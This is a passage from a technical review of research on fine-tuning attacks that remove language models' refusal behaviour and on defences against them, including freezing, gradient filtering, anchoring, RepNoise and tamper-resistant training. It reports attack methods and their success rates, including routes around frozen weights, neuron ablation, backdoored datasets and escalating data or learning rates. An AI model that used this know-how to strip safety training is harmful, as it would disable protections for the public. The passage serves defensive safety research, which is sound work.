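Wei and colleagues, crediting Lee and colleagues (2024), suggest that fine-tuning may create alternative pathways through other weights, which bypass the weights that produce refusals without needing to change them. Their table is consistent with this hypothesis but cannot confirm it, because it shows that refusal disappeared without identifying the weights responsible.

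Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, looked for the responsible weights. They studied Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that harmful fine-tuning in one language weakens refusal in others as well. To find the weights behind this, they compared each model before and after harmful fine-tuning and scored every weight by

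|Δw · ∂L/∂w|

where Δw is the distance the weight moved and L is the loss on a set of harmful answers. This is SNIP with the weight's movement in place of its size, so it picks out weights that training actually used. They took the top 20% for each of several languages and kept the weights that appeared on every list.

Next they went back to the safe model, froze those weights and repeated the same harmful fine-tuning. Then they scored the weights again and found a new set.

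The new set had no weights in common with the frozen one. This had to be true, because a frozen weight has a Δw of 0, so its score is 0 and it cannot reach the top of the ranking. Poppi and colleagues nevertheless present the lack of overlap as part of the confirmation.

A transplant experiment provides better evidence. Poppi and colleagues copied only the newly found weights into the original safe model and measured the violation rate, the share of harmful prompts for which two AI judges both marked the answer harmful. With English prompts, the rate for Qwen-2 rose from 0% to 30.5%, compared with 31.7% when they transplanted the set from the first, unfrozen run. Across the five languages they tested on Qwen-2, the rate averaged 23.6% with the new set and 25.6% with the old one, up from 3.7% for the safe model. Training with the old set frozen therefore changed other weights that did nearly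 the same damage.

Going by the paper's overlap figures, the replacement set seems to have been larger, at about 20% of Qwen-2's weights compared with about 9% for the original. If so, training needed roughly twice as many weights to get the same effect, much as the toy model has to spread its changes differently when part of the sum is frozen.

"Pathway" may suggest something more definite than the experiment shows. Fine-tuning could have built a new mechanism that bypasses refusal, or it could have increased the influence of weights that always contributed a little to the decision. The full harmful fine-tuning in English produced a violation rate of 50.8%, well above the 31.7% from transplanting the first set, so weights outside that set probably contributed to the violations even when nothing was frozen. Either account explains why freezing fails, and a defender would face the same problem.

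Poppi and colleagues froze a fairly small share of the model, and only once. After the freeze, the sets for different languages were almost identical, and they infer that few safety-related weights remained. A second or third round of freezing might still work better. Wei and colleagues' result with two thirds of the weights frozen is not encouraging, though they chose the weights differently.

### The experiments in which protection worked

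Several groups have nevertheless reported that protecting a small part of a model preserves refusal. They protected different parts of the model than Wei and colleagues did, and most also tested whether refusal persisted after a different kind of training.

#### A few units for a yes-or-no decision

The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis holds that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it. It treats this choice as a hidden yes-or-no classification and predicts that a few components can carry it out. According to North Carolina State University, where corresponding author Jung-Eun Kim is a computer scientist, the group used its findings to develop training techniques that limit the "alignment tax", the performance a model loses when developers make it safer.

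Kim's group sorted a model's units, roughly its neurons, by whether they matter for safety, utility, both or neither. They found that freezing about 7.5% of the units during fine-tuning preserved refusal while the model adapted to new tasks. This tests benign adaptation, in which the trainer wants the model to learn the new task and doesn't care whether it refuses.

Wei and colleagues froze a larger share, 9.61%, and preserved refusal on one request in a hundred. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the groups froze different things. Wei and colleagues froze about a tenth of the weights in every row, which leaves every neuron adjustable. The other group froze whole neurons, which fixes what each one computes from its inputs. Training can then change a frozen neuron's contribution only indirectly, by altering its inputs or how later layers use its output. The groups also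 chose their weights differently, and the length and intensity of the fine-tuning could matter as much as either of these differences.

The hypothesis gives no reason to expect refusal to resist an attack. If refusal depends on a single yes-or-no choice, a small set of units may be enough to preserve that choice when nobody is trying to change it. But an attacker has only that one choice to reverse, and can do so through any weights that feed into it or act on its result.

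#### Whole layers in the middle of the model

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) freezes on a larger scale. It identifies a small set of consecutive middle layers that are crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones, and trains only the rest of the model. This preserves much of the model's safety and its performance on the new task, and it takes less computing than full fine-tuning because the frozen layers need no updates.

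Baek's university slides on the paper describe tests with normal data, "implicit" attack data, data that plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behavior), and openly harmful data. These tests cover more than benign adaptation, but each dataset is fixed in advance. A motivated customer whose first attempt failed could choose different data or train for longer.

Freezing whole layers avoids one weakness of Wei and colleagues' method because it leaves no trainable weights in the sums those layers compute. But training can still change the inputs they receive from earlier layers or make later layers stop using their output. In the toy model, this would be like freezing the whole score but letting training change the threshold of 1. Raising the threshold to 2.1 would stop the model from refusing without changing the score.

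A provider would also have to know which layers to freeze. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues, a separate group, tried the original paper's procedure for finding the boundaries of these layers and could not replicate its results. A provider could still freeze a generous band of middle layers and check whether refusal survives, but this would leave less of the model to train for the customer's task.

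#### Strengthening the neurons that do not overlap

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, strengthened a model's safety neurons before the customer's fine-tuning, then let the fine-tuning change any weight. They define a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix, and count it as a safety neuron if removing it noticeably changes the model's internal state for every harmful request in a collection. These neurons held less than 1% of the weights.

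The basic method freezes everything except the safety neurons and trains those on 50 documents in which the model refuses harmful requests. It takes a few minutes and works well at first. For direct requests, the harmful score of Mistral-7B-Instruct (here the attack success rate, judged by keywords) fell from 36% to 0%, and its scores on general tests rose slightly.

Zhao and colleagues suspected that later fine-tuning would undo this strengthening if the model also used the safety neurons for ordinary tasks. They therefore searched for "foundation neurons", which the model consistently uses to process Wikipedia text, and made a second version of the method that strengthens only the safety neurons outside this group. They then fine-tuned the strengthened models on the training problems of GSM8K, a grade-school math test.

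| | Llama-2-7B harmful score | Llama-2-7B math | Mistral-7B harmful score | Mistral-7B math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before math training | 0 | 16.8 | 36 | 43.7 |
| After math training, nothing strengthened | 41 | 26.5 | 79 | 63.4 |
| After, all safety neurons strengthened | 38 | 27.2 | 72 | 61.8 |
| After, only non-overlapping ones strengthened | 26 | 26.2 | 41 | 63.2 |

Strengthening all the safety neurons hardly helped, because ordinary math training then removed nearly all the added safety, raising Mistral's harmful score for direct requests from 0 to 72. Leaving out the overlapping neurons, which ordinary processing also uses, cut the final score to 41 with no real loss in math performance. This contrast is some of the most direct evidence that overlap itself matters in benign fine-tuning, because the two versions differ mainly in whether they rely on those shared neurons.

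The remaining damage is considerable. A Llama model that had refused every test request complied with about a quarter of them after training only on arithmetic word problems. Mistral's 41 is close to the original model's 36, but a fairer comparison would be with the strengthened model just before math training. Zhao and colleagues do not report that figure, which was probably much lower than 36. They attribute the remaining harm to a shortage of safety neurons that do not overlap with foundation neurons. If so, entanglement limits the method, because a developer can strengthen only the separate neurons the model already has.

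Unlike freezing, this approach is applied by the developer in advance, so it needs no control over later training and could in principle help people who download an open-weight model. But Zhao and colleagues tested it only against accidental erosion of refusal. Storing refusal in few neurons may even be a disadvantage against a motivated fine-tuner, because switching off about 0.5% of Llama-2's neurons raised its average harmful score from 4 to 87 with little loss of general ability.

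Researchers also disagree about which neurons are safety-critical. Zhao and colleagues found that safety neurons for different languages typically overlapped by less than 30%, while Poppi and colleagues found large overlaps between the weights that harmful fine-tuning uses in different languages. The two groups measured different things, the first how a safe model handles requests and the second what training changes. Even so, a provider who protected neurons found with English requests could not assume that refusal in Thai or Vietnamese was equally protected.

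### What freezing can be used for

The successes and failures are compatible if training can weaken refusal by changing many different sets of weights, and changes whichever ones are left unprotected. Protecting a well-chosen part of the model can then help refusal survive more ordinary training. It cannot limit the total damage, because changes to the unprotected weights can still combine to produce the same effect.

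The type of training matters as well as its length. Training on all of GSM8K's about 7,500 training problems left Llama-2 with a harmful score of 41, while 100 Alpaca examples took the same model to 94 in Wei and colleagues' experiment. Math problems probably conflict less directly with refusal than general instructions do. Protecting a few units or layers has the best chance of working when the fine-tuning task is narrow and harmless, and such tasks are a large part of what businesses want from fine-tuning.

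For a provider of hosted fine-tuning, freezing whole units or layers may therefore be worth offering to honest customers, as long as someone tests refusal after each run. A good result on one customer's data does not show that the next customer's model will be safe, since the next dataset may be longer or push harder against refusal. The case for freezing is much weaker when a customer wants to remove refusal. Poppi and colleagues' experiment is the closest to that situation. They repeated the same fine-tuning without adapting it to the freeze, and it still got around the freeze by changing other weights.

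Freezing also treats each weight as either fixed or free, which makes it a crude way to protect a behavior that depends on sums. In the toy model, half of the hundred weights could rise by 0.2 and the other half fall by 0.2, and the score would stay at 2.0. Training on a customer's task could make large changes like this without affecting refusal, but freezing those weights would prevent all such changes. Wei and colleagues froze only individual weights because their method offered no easy way to freeze a direction.

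## Do penalties and projections during training work better?

A provider that runs the training can use more flexible methods than freezing individual weights. It can penalize distance from the safe model, remove part of each training step, correct the model afterwards, or limit how much its internal states change.

Most tests of these methods simulate a customer whose data mix examples of a harmless task with some harmful examples. Unless noted otherwise, the harmful score below is the percentage of answers to harmful requests that an AI classifier flags as unsafe.

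### Penalizing distance from the safe model

The simplest penalty, λ‖Δθ‖², treats all weights alike. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017 to keep neural networks from forgetting old tasks, charges more for moving the important ones:

minimize over θ: L_user(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_user is the loss on the customer's data and θ* is the safe model. Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i, which measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to that weight. EWC is a softer form of freezing because it nearly freezes weights with a large Fᵢ and leaves those with a small Fᵢ nearly free.

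EWC did badly when Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested it on Llama-2-7B in *Lisa*. They fine-tuned the model on SST-2, a task of labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with between 0% and 30% harmful examples in the training data. EWC lowered the average harmful score from 48.3 to 42.9, but accuracy fell from 95% to 18%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the model probably often failed to produce either label.

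Lisa, their own method, alternates between the provider's safety examples and the customer's data. In each phase it penalizes distance from the point where the previous phase ended:

safety phase: minimize L_safe(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − θ_user‖²

customer phase: minimize L_user(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − θ_safe‖²

Here θ_user and θ_safe are the weights at the end of the last customer and safety phases, respectively, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. With ordinary fine-tuning, the harmful score was 34.6 after training on clean data and 53.6 when 30% of the data were harmful. With Lisa, the scores were 34.9 and 43.6, so Lisa prevented about half of the increase. Its average accuracy was only half a point lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

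However, SST-2 is an easy task. On the math test GSM8K, Lisa reduced Llama-2's accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9%, but it raised Mistral's from 24.3% to 28.0%.

Huang and colleagues also tested the distance penalty without the safety examples. It kept the harmful score between 31 and 34 even as the harmful share of the data rose to 30%, but SST-2 accuracy dropped to 87%. A strong enough penalty can preserve refusal, since in the extreme case the model never leaves its starting point. The penalty is useful only if some setting preserves refusal while still letting the model learn the customer's task.

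### Filtering the gradient

A distance penalty ignores which way the weights are moving. SafeGrad, the method that Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose, compares two gradients at every step. The first, g_user, comes from the customer's data. The second, g_align, comes from a small set of safety examples. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps the customer's task would increase the safety loss, and SafeGrad removes the conflicting part:

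g′_user = g_user − [(g_user · g_align) / ‖g_align‖²] g_align

For example, if g_user is (3, −1) and g_align is (0, 1), the dot product is −1 and the corrected gradient g′_user is (3, 0). The training step then uses g′_user plus a multiple of g_align, so it also reinforces refusal.

The conflict is usually a small part of the gradient. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients, which is −1 when they are exactly opposed and 0 when they are perpendicular. It was 0.02 for harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data were harmful, and −0.16 when all of them were. The filter removes a share of the gradient's squared length equal to the square of the cosine, which is under 3% even in the last case. This explains why filtering reduces task performance so little, but it also means that nearly all of the gradient from wholly harmful data passes through the filter.

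SafeGrad nevertheless worked well when the training data mixed harmful and ordinary examples. For Gemma-3-4B on SST-2, with 5% to 25% harmful examples, the harmful score averaged 4.0, compared with 49.4 for ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. Mixing 100 safety examples into the customer's data gave a harmful score of 3.1 when 5% of the examples were harmful, but 37.5 when 25% were.

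Some of this success comes from the choice of safety loss. SafeGrad penalizes any difference between the fine-tuned model's word probabilities and the safe model's on harmful prompts, instead of training on written refusals. With only ten safety prompts, this penalty gave a harmful score of 4.6, compared with 31.5 for a version trained on refusals. The version with the penalty needed almost four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning, partly because the provider must run the safe model alongside the new one.

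When the safety and task gradients conflict, *NeuronGuard* instead chooses at random which one to adjust, so that it doesn't consistently favor either goal. This may be fairer to the customer's task, but in about half of the conflicts it adjusts the safety gradient to accommodate the task.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, try to make harmful gradients less effective before any customer data arrive. During safety training, the provider solves

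minimize over θ: L_safe(θ) + λ [L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ − α ∇L_harm(θ) / ‖∇L_harm(θ)‖)]

L_harm is the loss on harmful examples, and the second term in the brackets is that loss after one simulated harmful training step of size α. The full bracketed expression measures how much the step would lower the loss. Keeping it small moves the model toward weights from which harmful training progresses slowly. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* uses nearly the same calculation in a defense from September 2026.

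Booster reduced Llama-2-7B's average harmful score from 33.6 to 10.9 across datasets with 0% to 20% harmful examples. But it mostly delays the damage rather than preventing it. With 10% harmful data, the score was 3.8 after training on 500 examples and 50.9 after training on 2,500. A customer could get past the defense by supplying more data of the same kind.

### Correcting the model after training

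A provider can also train normally and repair the model afterward. Training cannot adapt to this repair as it can to penalties and filters, but the provider has to know what to correct.

Safe LoRA and the more selective method of Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Safety Continual Projection for Fine-Tuned Large Language Models without Retraining*, both take their idea of safety from the developer's own alignment training. For each weight matrix they take the alignment update V (aligned minus pretrained weights) and use it to filter the LoRA correction BA that the customer's training produced. In the second method the filter is

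C = VVᵀ / dim(V), and B becomes CB for the selected neurons

Multiplying by C scales each direction in B according to how much alignment training changed the weights along it, so directions that alignment barely changed shrink to almost nothing. For the selected neurons, the method therefore undoes much of the customer's training and keeps mainly the part that lies along the alignment update.

Safe LoRA applies its filter to whole layers, choosing those whose weights the filter would change most. Han and colleagues choose individual neurons that are important for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones. They choose more neurons in layers about a third of the way through the model, where aligned and unaligned models start to treat harmful prompts differently.

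GPT-4o rated an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is more harmful. After the model trained on Alpaca, its answers averaged 2.94. Editing 5.4% of the parameters lowered the average to 1.02, compared with 1.55 for Safe LoRA. After training on GSM8K, the method lowered the average from 3.95 to 1.94 and reduced accuracy by only one point. However, in a keyword test, 45% of the answers still counted as failures to refuse, down from 58%.

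Both training sets were harmless, so these results concern accidental erosion. The alignment update may also not point specifically toward safety, since Ponkshe and colleagues found that its main directions amplify useful and harmful changes alike.

Other methods avoid relying on that direction. In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) build a reference model with exaggerated safety features, find the safety-critical neurons that fine-tuning has changed most, and replace them with the reference model's versions. They report large gains in safety with little loss of task accuracy. But the safety regions this LoRA method finds varied greatly when Li, Su and colleagues changed the dataset used to identify them, so the choice of neurons to restore may be fragile. SaLoRA is closer to freezing because it tries to keep safety-critical parameters as constant as possible during training.

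### Limiting changes in internal states

Vaccine starts from the idea that harmful training breaks refusal by moving the model's internal states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Researchers call this movement embedding drift. For an input x, it is the distance ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ*(x)‖ between the fine-tuned model's states and the safe model's. Vaccine tries to make the model tolerate drift by practicing against it during safety training:

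minimize over θ: max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L_safe(θ, e)

Here e is a disturbance added to the internal states. The inner step finds the disturbance of size ρ that harms refusal most, and the outer step trains the model to refuse despite it. In the Booster experiments, Vaccine lowered the average harmful score only from 33.6 to 28.2. When 5% of the data were harmful, it lowered the score from 21.9 to 12.1, but at 10% or more it hardly helped, perhaps because real training moves the states in ways that the simulated disturbances do not cover.

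### Losing refusal without moving far

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested whether the quantities these methods limit are closely related to refusal. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on SST-2 data with 10% harmful examples for 50 passes instead of the usual 20. The harmful scores of the existing defenses in the comparison exceeded 30 within ten passes.

They then tested the distance idea directly by training the model on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on its distance from the safe model. At step 60 the harmful score was 8 and the distance was 0.90. By step 600 the score had risen to 73, while the distance had fallen slightly to 0.88. Unpenalized training on 500 harmless SST-2 examples moved the weights by more than 2, so a limit loose enough to allow that run would also have allowed the harmful one.

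Limits on internal drift failed in a similar way. With a penalty on changes to the internal states in every layer, drift stayed at about 35 between steps 120 and 480, which is less than harmless training normally causes, but the harmful score rose from 12 to 59.

Lu and colleagues explain both results by parameter redundancy. A cap on distance is a single condition on millions of trainable numbers. Two models that are each 0.9 away from the safe model can be as much as 1.8 away from each other, so training can move the weights a long way without taking them any farther from the safe model. In the earlier toy model, a move of 0.11 was enough to end refusal. A cap on drift leaves similar freedom, because it limits how much the internal states change but not what the changes mean.

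Blocking particular directions has the same problem. Lu and colleagues confined harmful training to randomly chosen directions, and it still removed refusal in all eight attempts. The resulting weight changes were almost perpendicular to one another. They also prove that a random direction will almost certainly allow some initial progress toward harmful behavior. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee training will succeed, so only the eight trials support the stronger claim that it does.

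*Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) reports related evidence on two other defenses, AsFT and SafeInstruct, which mixes safety examples into the training data. Under both, training on harmful or harmless data still produced gradients that degraded safety. The defenses may improve the model's answers for a while without removing the gradients that eventually undo the improvement.

These stress tests were harsh because they used only harmful data, which a provider's filters might catch, and soft penalties. A stronger penalty could have held the model closer. Huang and colleagues' distance-only experiment shows that this can work, though it lowered accuracy on an easy task by eight points. The stress tests therefore show that a provider cannot treat a small distance or drift as evidence that refusal is intact, but they do not prove that every distance limit fails.

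### How harmless training can bend toward refusal

Redundancy explains how training aimed at harmful behavior gets around a limit, but it doesn't explain why harmless training damages refusal at all. If refusal depended on 1,000 directions in a model with eight billion weights, a random update would put only about one eight-millionth of its squared length into them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proposes a three-step explanation based on curvature.

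A model with only two weights, x and y, illustrates all three. Both weights start at 0. Suppose refusal depends only on y, and moving y away from 0 does damage of ½λy². Suppose also that the customer's loss is −x − cxy, where c is a positive constant. Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers this loss:

dx/dt = 1 + cy

dy/dt = cx

The first step is low-rank sensitivity, which means that safety is sensitive to only a few directions in weight space. Here it is sensitive to y and indifferent to x. In a real model, the damage from a small change Δθ is approximately

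damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is the full Fisher matrix, whose diagonal EWC uses as its importance scores. The condition requires a few directions to account for nearly all of F. Damage is quadratic in movement along them, so moving twice as far does four times the harm.

The second step is initial orthogonality. At the start x is 0, so dy/dt is 0 and all the movement is in x. A defender who checks the first gradient therefore finds nothing to remove.

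The third is curvature coupling, in which progress on the task changes the gradient until it points partly into the sensitive directions. As x grows, y begins to move too. Early in training x is about t, so dy/dt is about ct and

y ≈ ct²/2

damage ≈ ½λ(ct²/2)² = λc²t⁴/8

The drift grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of the drift, so the damage grows with the fourth power of training time. With c = 1, the drift y is 0.005 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2, so it quadruples when the training time doubles. An observer would see almost no change for a while, then what looks like a sudden collapse.

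The general argument has the same form. If g is the initial gradient of the customer's loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, the path of training is

Δθ(t) = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + terms of order t³

Initial orthogonality makes the first term harmless. Under curvature coupling, Hg has a component in the sensitive directions whose size, weighted by F for its effect on safety, is at least γ. Its contribution grows as γt²/2, and the damage as γ²t⁴/8.

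#### What the theory assumes

The fourth-power law covers only part of early training. Real gradients are never exactly perpendicular to the sensitive directions, so at first a small linear drift dominates the quadratic one, and later the higher-order terms dominate. The theory also treats training steps as infinitely small, and it measures damage by the probability of ideal answers rather than by how often the model refuses. It initially assumes that the safe model already behaves ideally, although an appendix relaxes this assumption.

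The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error of order t³ from a quantity of order t⁴ and concludes that the remainder grows as t⁴. But t³ is larger than t⁴ when t is small (a hundred times larger at t = 0.01), so the proof guarantees nothing there unless the error is much smaller than its stated bound. The two-weight model avoids this problem because x has no effect on refusal. In general, the cubic error would disappear if the initial direction had exactly no first-order effect on the model's safe answers, but the stated conditions require only approximate orthogonality.

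#### What the experiments confirm

In the paper's experiments, a few directions dominated the Fisher matrix in each group of weights examined, which supports low-rank sensitivity. However, the estimate used only 100 safe answers. If each answer contributed one gradient, the matrix could have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096, so some of the concentration would come from the small sample.

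A second experiment used an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, to estimate how much a finished fine-tuning run had moved the model in sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, the score was higher for openly harmful data and for bad medical or financial advice than for ordinary tasks. It failed to pick out 100 Alpaca examples selected for their tendency to break safety, and it did not predict harm reliably for LoRA. Computing it requires the trained weights, so a provider could use it to check a model before release but not to screen a dataset before training.

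The conditions under which the paper calls degradation inevitable do not always seem to hold. LoRA training on 100 math problems or on dialogue summaries barely changed Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness rating, which went from 1.11 to 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 5. Training Qwen3-1.7B on 100 math problems raised its rating from 1.24 to 3.63, a larger increase than 100 random Alpaca examples caused. The effect of a harmless task on refusal evidently depends on the model as well as the data.

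No experiment measured curvature coupling, which would have taken too much computation, or tested whether damage grows as the fourth power of training time. So the part of the theory that distinguishes it from simpler accounts of overlap is still a hypothesis. If it is right, defenders need to keep checking for drift during training, because a projection based on the first gradient will miss drift that develops later. SafeGrad already recomputes its safety gradient at each step, so in the two-weight model it would start removing the movement in y almost as soon as it appeared.

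### Anchoring the model's last internal state

Lu and colleagues conclude that a defender should constrain a place that harmful behavior cannot avoid. They choose the final internal state h, from which the model computes a score for every possible next word or word piece t:

score(t) = hᵀw_t

The vector w_t for that word piece stays fixed during training. The model can begin a harmful answer only if h gives a high score to the answer's first word piece, regardless of what happens in earlier layers.

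Their method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization, records the safe model's final state for K harmful prompts, the anchors. During fine-tuning it penalizes any change in those states:

minimize over θ: L_user(θ) + λ (1/K) Σₖ ‖h_θ(xₖ) − h_safe(xₖ)‖²

The main experiments used eight anchors and λ = 50. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks, each with 10% harmful data, and averaged the results. The comparison includes DeepAlign, which keeps the probabilities of an answer's first few word pieces close to the safe model's.

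| Method | Harmful score | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Vaccine | 62.5 | 73.3 |
| Booster | 62.3 | 73.7 |
| Lisa | 52.5 | 73.5 |
| DeepAlign | 25.1 | 76.0 |
| Safety Bottleneck Regularization | 5.7 | 78.2 |

The two methods that act at or next to the model's output did far better than the three that constrain its interior. An experiment that varied the anchor's position supports this. Anchoring the internal states at layer 2 gave a harmful score of 76.8 on SST-2. The score was still 55.9 at layer 30 but fell to 5.8 at layer 32, the last layer. Apparently, later layers can rebuild harmful behavior after an earlier constraint.

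The protection also lasted through 50 passes over the data. With 30% harmful examples, the harmful score on SST-2 was 7.3 for Llama and 10.3 for Gemma-1.1-7B. On a backdoored dataset, in which harmful answers appear only after a hidden trigger, the score was 4.7, compared with 65.7 for ordinary fine-tuning.

A single anchor was enough to lower the score to about 6. Lu and colleagues attribute this to how the safe model groups harmful requests. The final states for 100 unseen harmful requests were at an average distance of 2.5 from an anchor, compared with 6.8 for 100 harmless inputs. But the harmless inputs were film-review sentences from SST-2, which differ from harmful questions in subject and form as well as harmfulness, so the two groups are easy to separate. Harmless questions that sound alarming would be a better test, and none of the four tasks shows whether the method makes a model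 refuse more of those.

The bottleneck also directly constrains only how the answer begins, because the penalty applies to the state at the end of the prompt. That is usually enough, since an answer that opens with a refusal tends to continue as one. But the argument that harmful behavior must pass through the anchored state does not cover the rest of the answer. Redundancy also remains, because the weights can still change in countless ways without altering the anchored states. The defense depends on those changes not weakening refusal of other harmful requests.

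Results for the same defense can also vary greatly between laboratories. On SST-2 with 1,000 examples and 10% harmful data, Booster scored 8.3 in its developers' test on Llama-2-7B and 59.8 in Lu and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-8B. The new method needs testing by people who did not design it. Those tests should include a customer who knows about the anchors and chooses data to get around them, because the harmful data in these experiments were not designed to defeat this defense.

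For a provider of hosted fine-tuning, anchoring and SafeGrad are still the most promising of these methods against mixed data, though Lu and colleagues did not test SafeGrad. Both compare the new model with the safe one on harmful prompts throughout training. With eight anchors, the new method adds only about 7% more computation, so an honest user of an open-weight model could also apply it. But like any penalty, it does nothing against a motivated fine-tuner who holds the weights.

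## Can a model be released so that its weights resist retraining?

Anchoring and gradient filtering work only when the person running the training wants to keep refusal, so a developer who publishes the weights needs a defense that is complete before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't recall them afterward, and that a later fix reaches only the users who choose to install it. The defense therefore has to withstand attacks that nobody had thought of at release.

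### Four conditions for a hardened model

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* judges a hardened model by the four conditions given earlier: resistance to harmful training, stability on harmless tasks, generalization to harmful data the developer never saw, and trainability on new harmless tasks. Each condition rules out a trivial way of meeting another. For example, replacing the weights with random numbers would meet the resistance condition, because an attacker would have to train a model from scratch, but it would fail stability, because the released model would be useless.

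A model's resistance to retraining can generalize in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, the model resists training on an attacker's new examples if they come from the same domain as the developer's. In the stronger sense, resistance extends to other domains, so a model hardened against training on toxic writing, for example, would also resist training on harmful questions and answers. The paper leaves open how much generalization is realistic to expect.

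It also advises developers to set φ, the most harmfulness they will accept, at the original model's level before any attack. Testers should try learning rates (step sizes) from too low to teach the model anything to so high that they ruin it, and should include attacks by someone who knows how the defense works. Early tests of the two best-known defenses covered only part of this range.

### Representation noising

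Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to meet all four conditions. They started from evidence that ordinary safety training merely steers around harmful abilities. Their method, RepNoise, tries to destroy the internal structure that harmful training would reuse. Before release, the developer trains the model to minimize

L_harmless + α L_noise − β L_harm

L_harmless is the ordinary loss on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves the model's usefulness. L_harm is the loss on harmful answers, which training raises because of the minus sign, making such answers less likely. L_noise measures how far the model's internal states for harmful text are from random noise, so lowering it scrambles those states in every layer. The constants α and β set the strength of the last two terms.

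The noise term matters because raising L_harm alone mostly changes the last layers and leaves the earlier ones able to support harmful answers. Rosati and colleagues tested whether depth matters by freezing some layers while applying RepNoise. Freezing layers 20 to 31 made almost no difference, but when roughly the first ten layers were frozen, the defense gave no protection.

Researchers tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7b-chat by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates. A classifier scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. The original model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. RepNoise lowered scores on seven standard benchmarks by at most 0.02, and the RepNoise model learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did. When the researchers left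 five categories of harm out of the hardening data and then fine-tuned the model on those categories, its harmfulness scores were still no higher than 0.14.

On these results, RepNoise met every condition except the stronger form of generalization. Rosati and colleagues reported that hardening a model against training on harmful question-answering did not protect it against training on toxic text, and that even a different set of harmful questions could break the defense. Higher learning rates and more data could also break it.

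One of the paper's control experiments also shows a problem with the measurement. A model with random weights, and so no prior knowledge, scored between 0.82 and 0.86 for harmfulness after training on 10,000 harmful examples. This was higher than the real model's score, because the random model had learned to imitate the text in the dataset. A high harmfulness score therefore doesn't show that an attacker has a model that can help with anything.

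### Tamper-resistant training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, had the developer rehearse the attack. Their method is called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or "unlearning", which trains a model to lose its knowledge of a subject. The second stage repeats three steps:

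1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps.
2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become.
3. Adjust the original weights in a direction that should make the attacked copy safer, while preserving performance on ordinary text.

In symbols, the developer solves

minimize over θ: λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

The E stands for an average over simulated attacks. L_TR is high when the attacked copy is unsafe, L_retain is high when the model has lost ordinary ability, and the two λs set the balance between them. Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the copy after 64 steps would take a great deal of computation. TAR instead treats the attack as adding a fixed change to the weights, and applies the gradient measured on the copy directly to the original.

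The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to make that loss spike for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Rewarding high entropy, which means spreading probability almost evenly over the possible next words, worked better and eventually held the simulated attacker back for all 64 steps.

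Their main results concern hazardous knowledge rather than refusal. They used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons without asking for dangerous details. The table gives the biology results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over 26 fine-tuning attacks. Guessing would score 25%. RMU and LLMU are earlier unlearning methods.

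| Defense | Ordinary subjects | Hazardous biology at release | Hazardous biology after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The earlier methods hid the knowledge at release but lost nearly all their effect under attack. TAR kept accuracy on that knowledge fairly close to guessing, but accuracy on ordinary subjects fell by almost 13 points. TAR resisted lightweight methods such as LoRA less reliably.

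In the first report on TAR, the benefit was much smaller for refusal. Across five fine-tuning attacks, the attack success rate averaged 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, from 8.1 to 6.3. These results gave little reason to think that TAR could keep a model refusing after fine-tuning.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

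Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the models the two groups had released. They used only attacks of the kind each defense was supposed to withstand.

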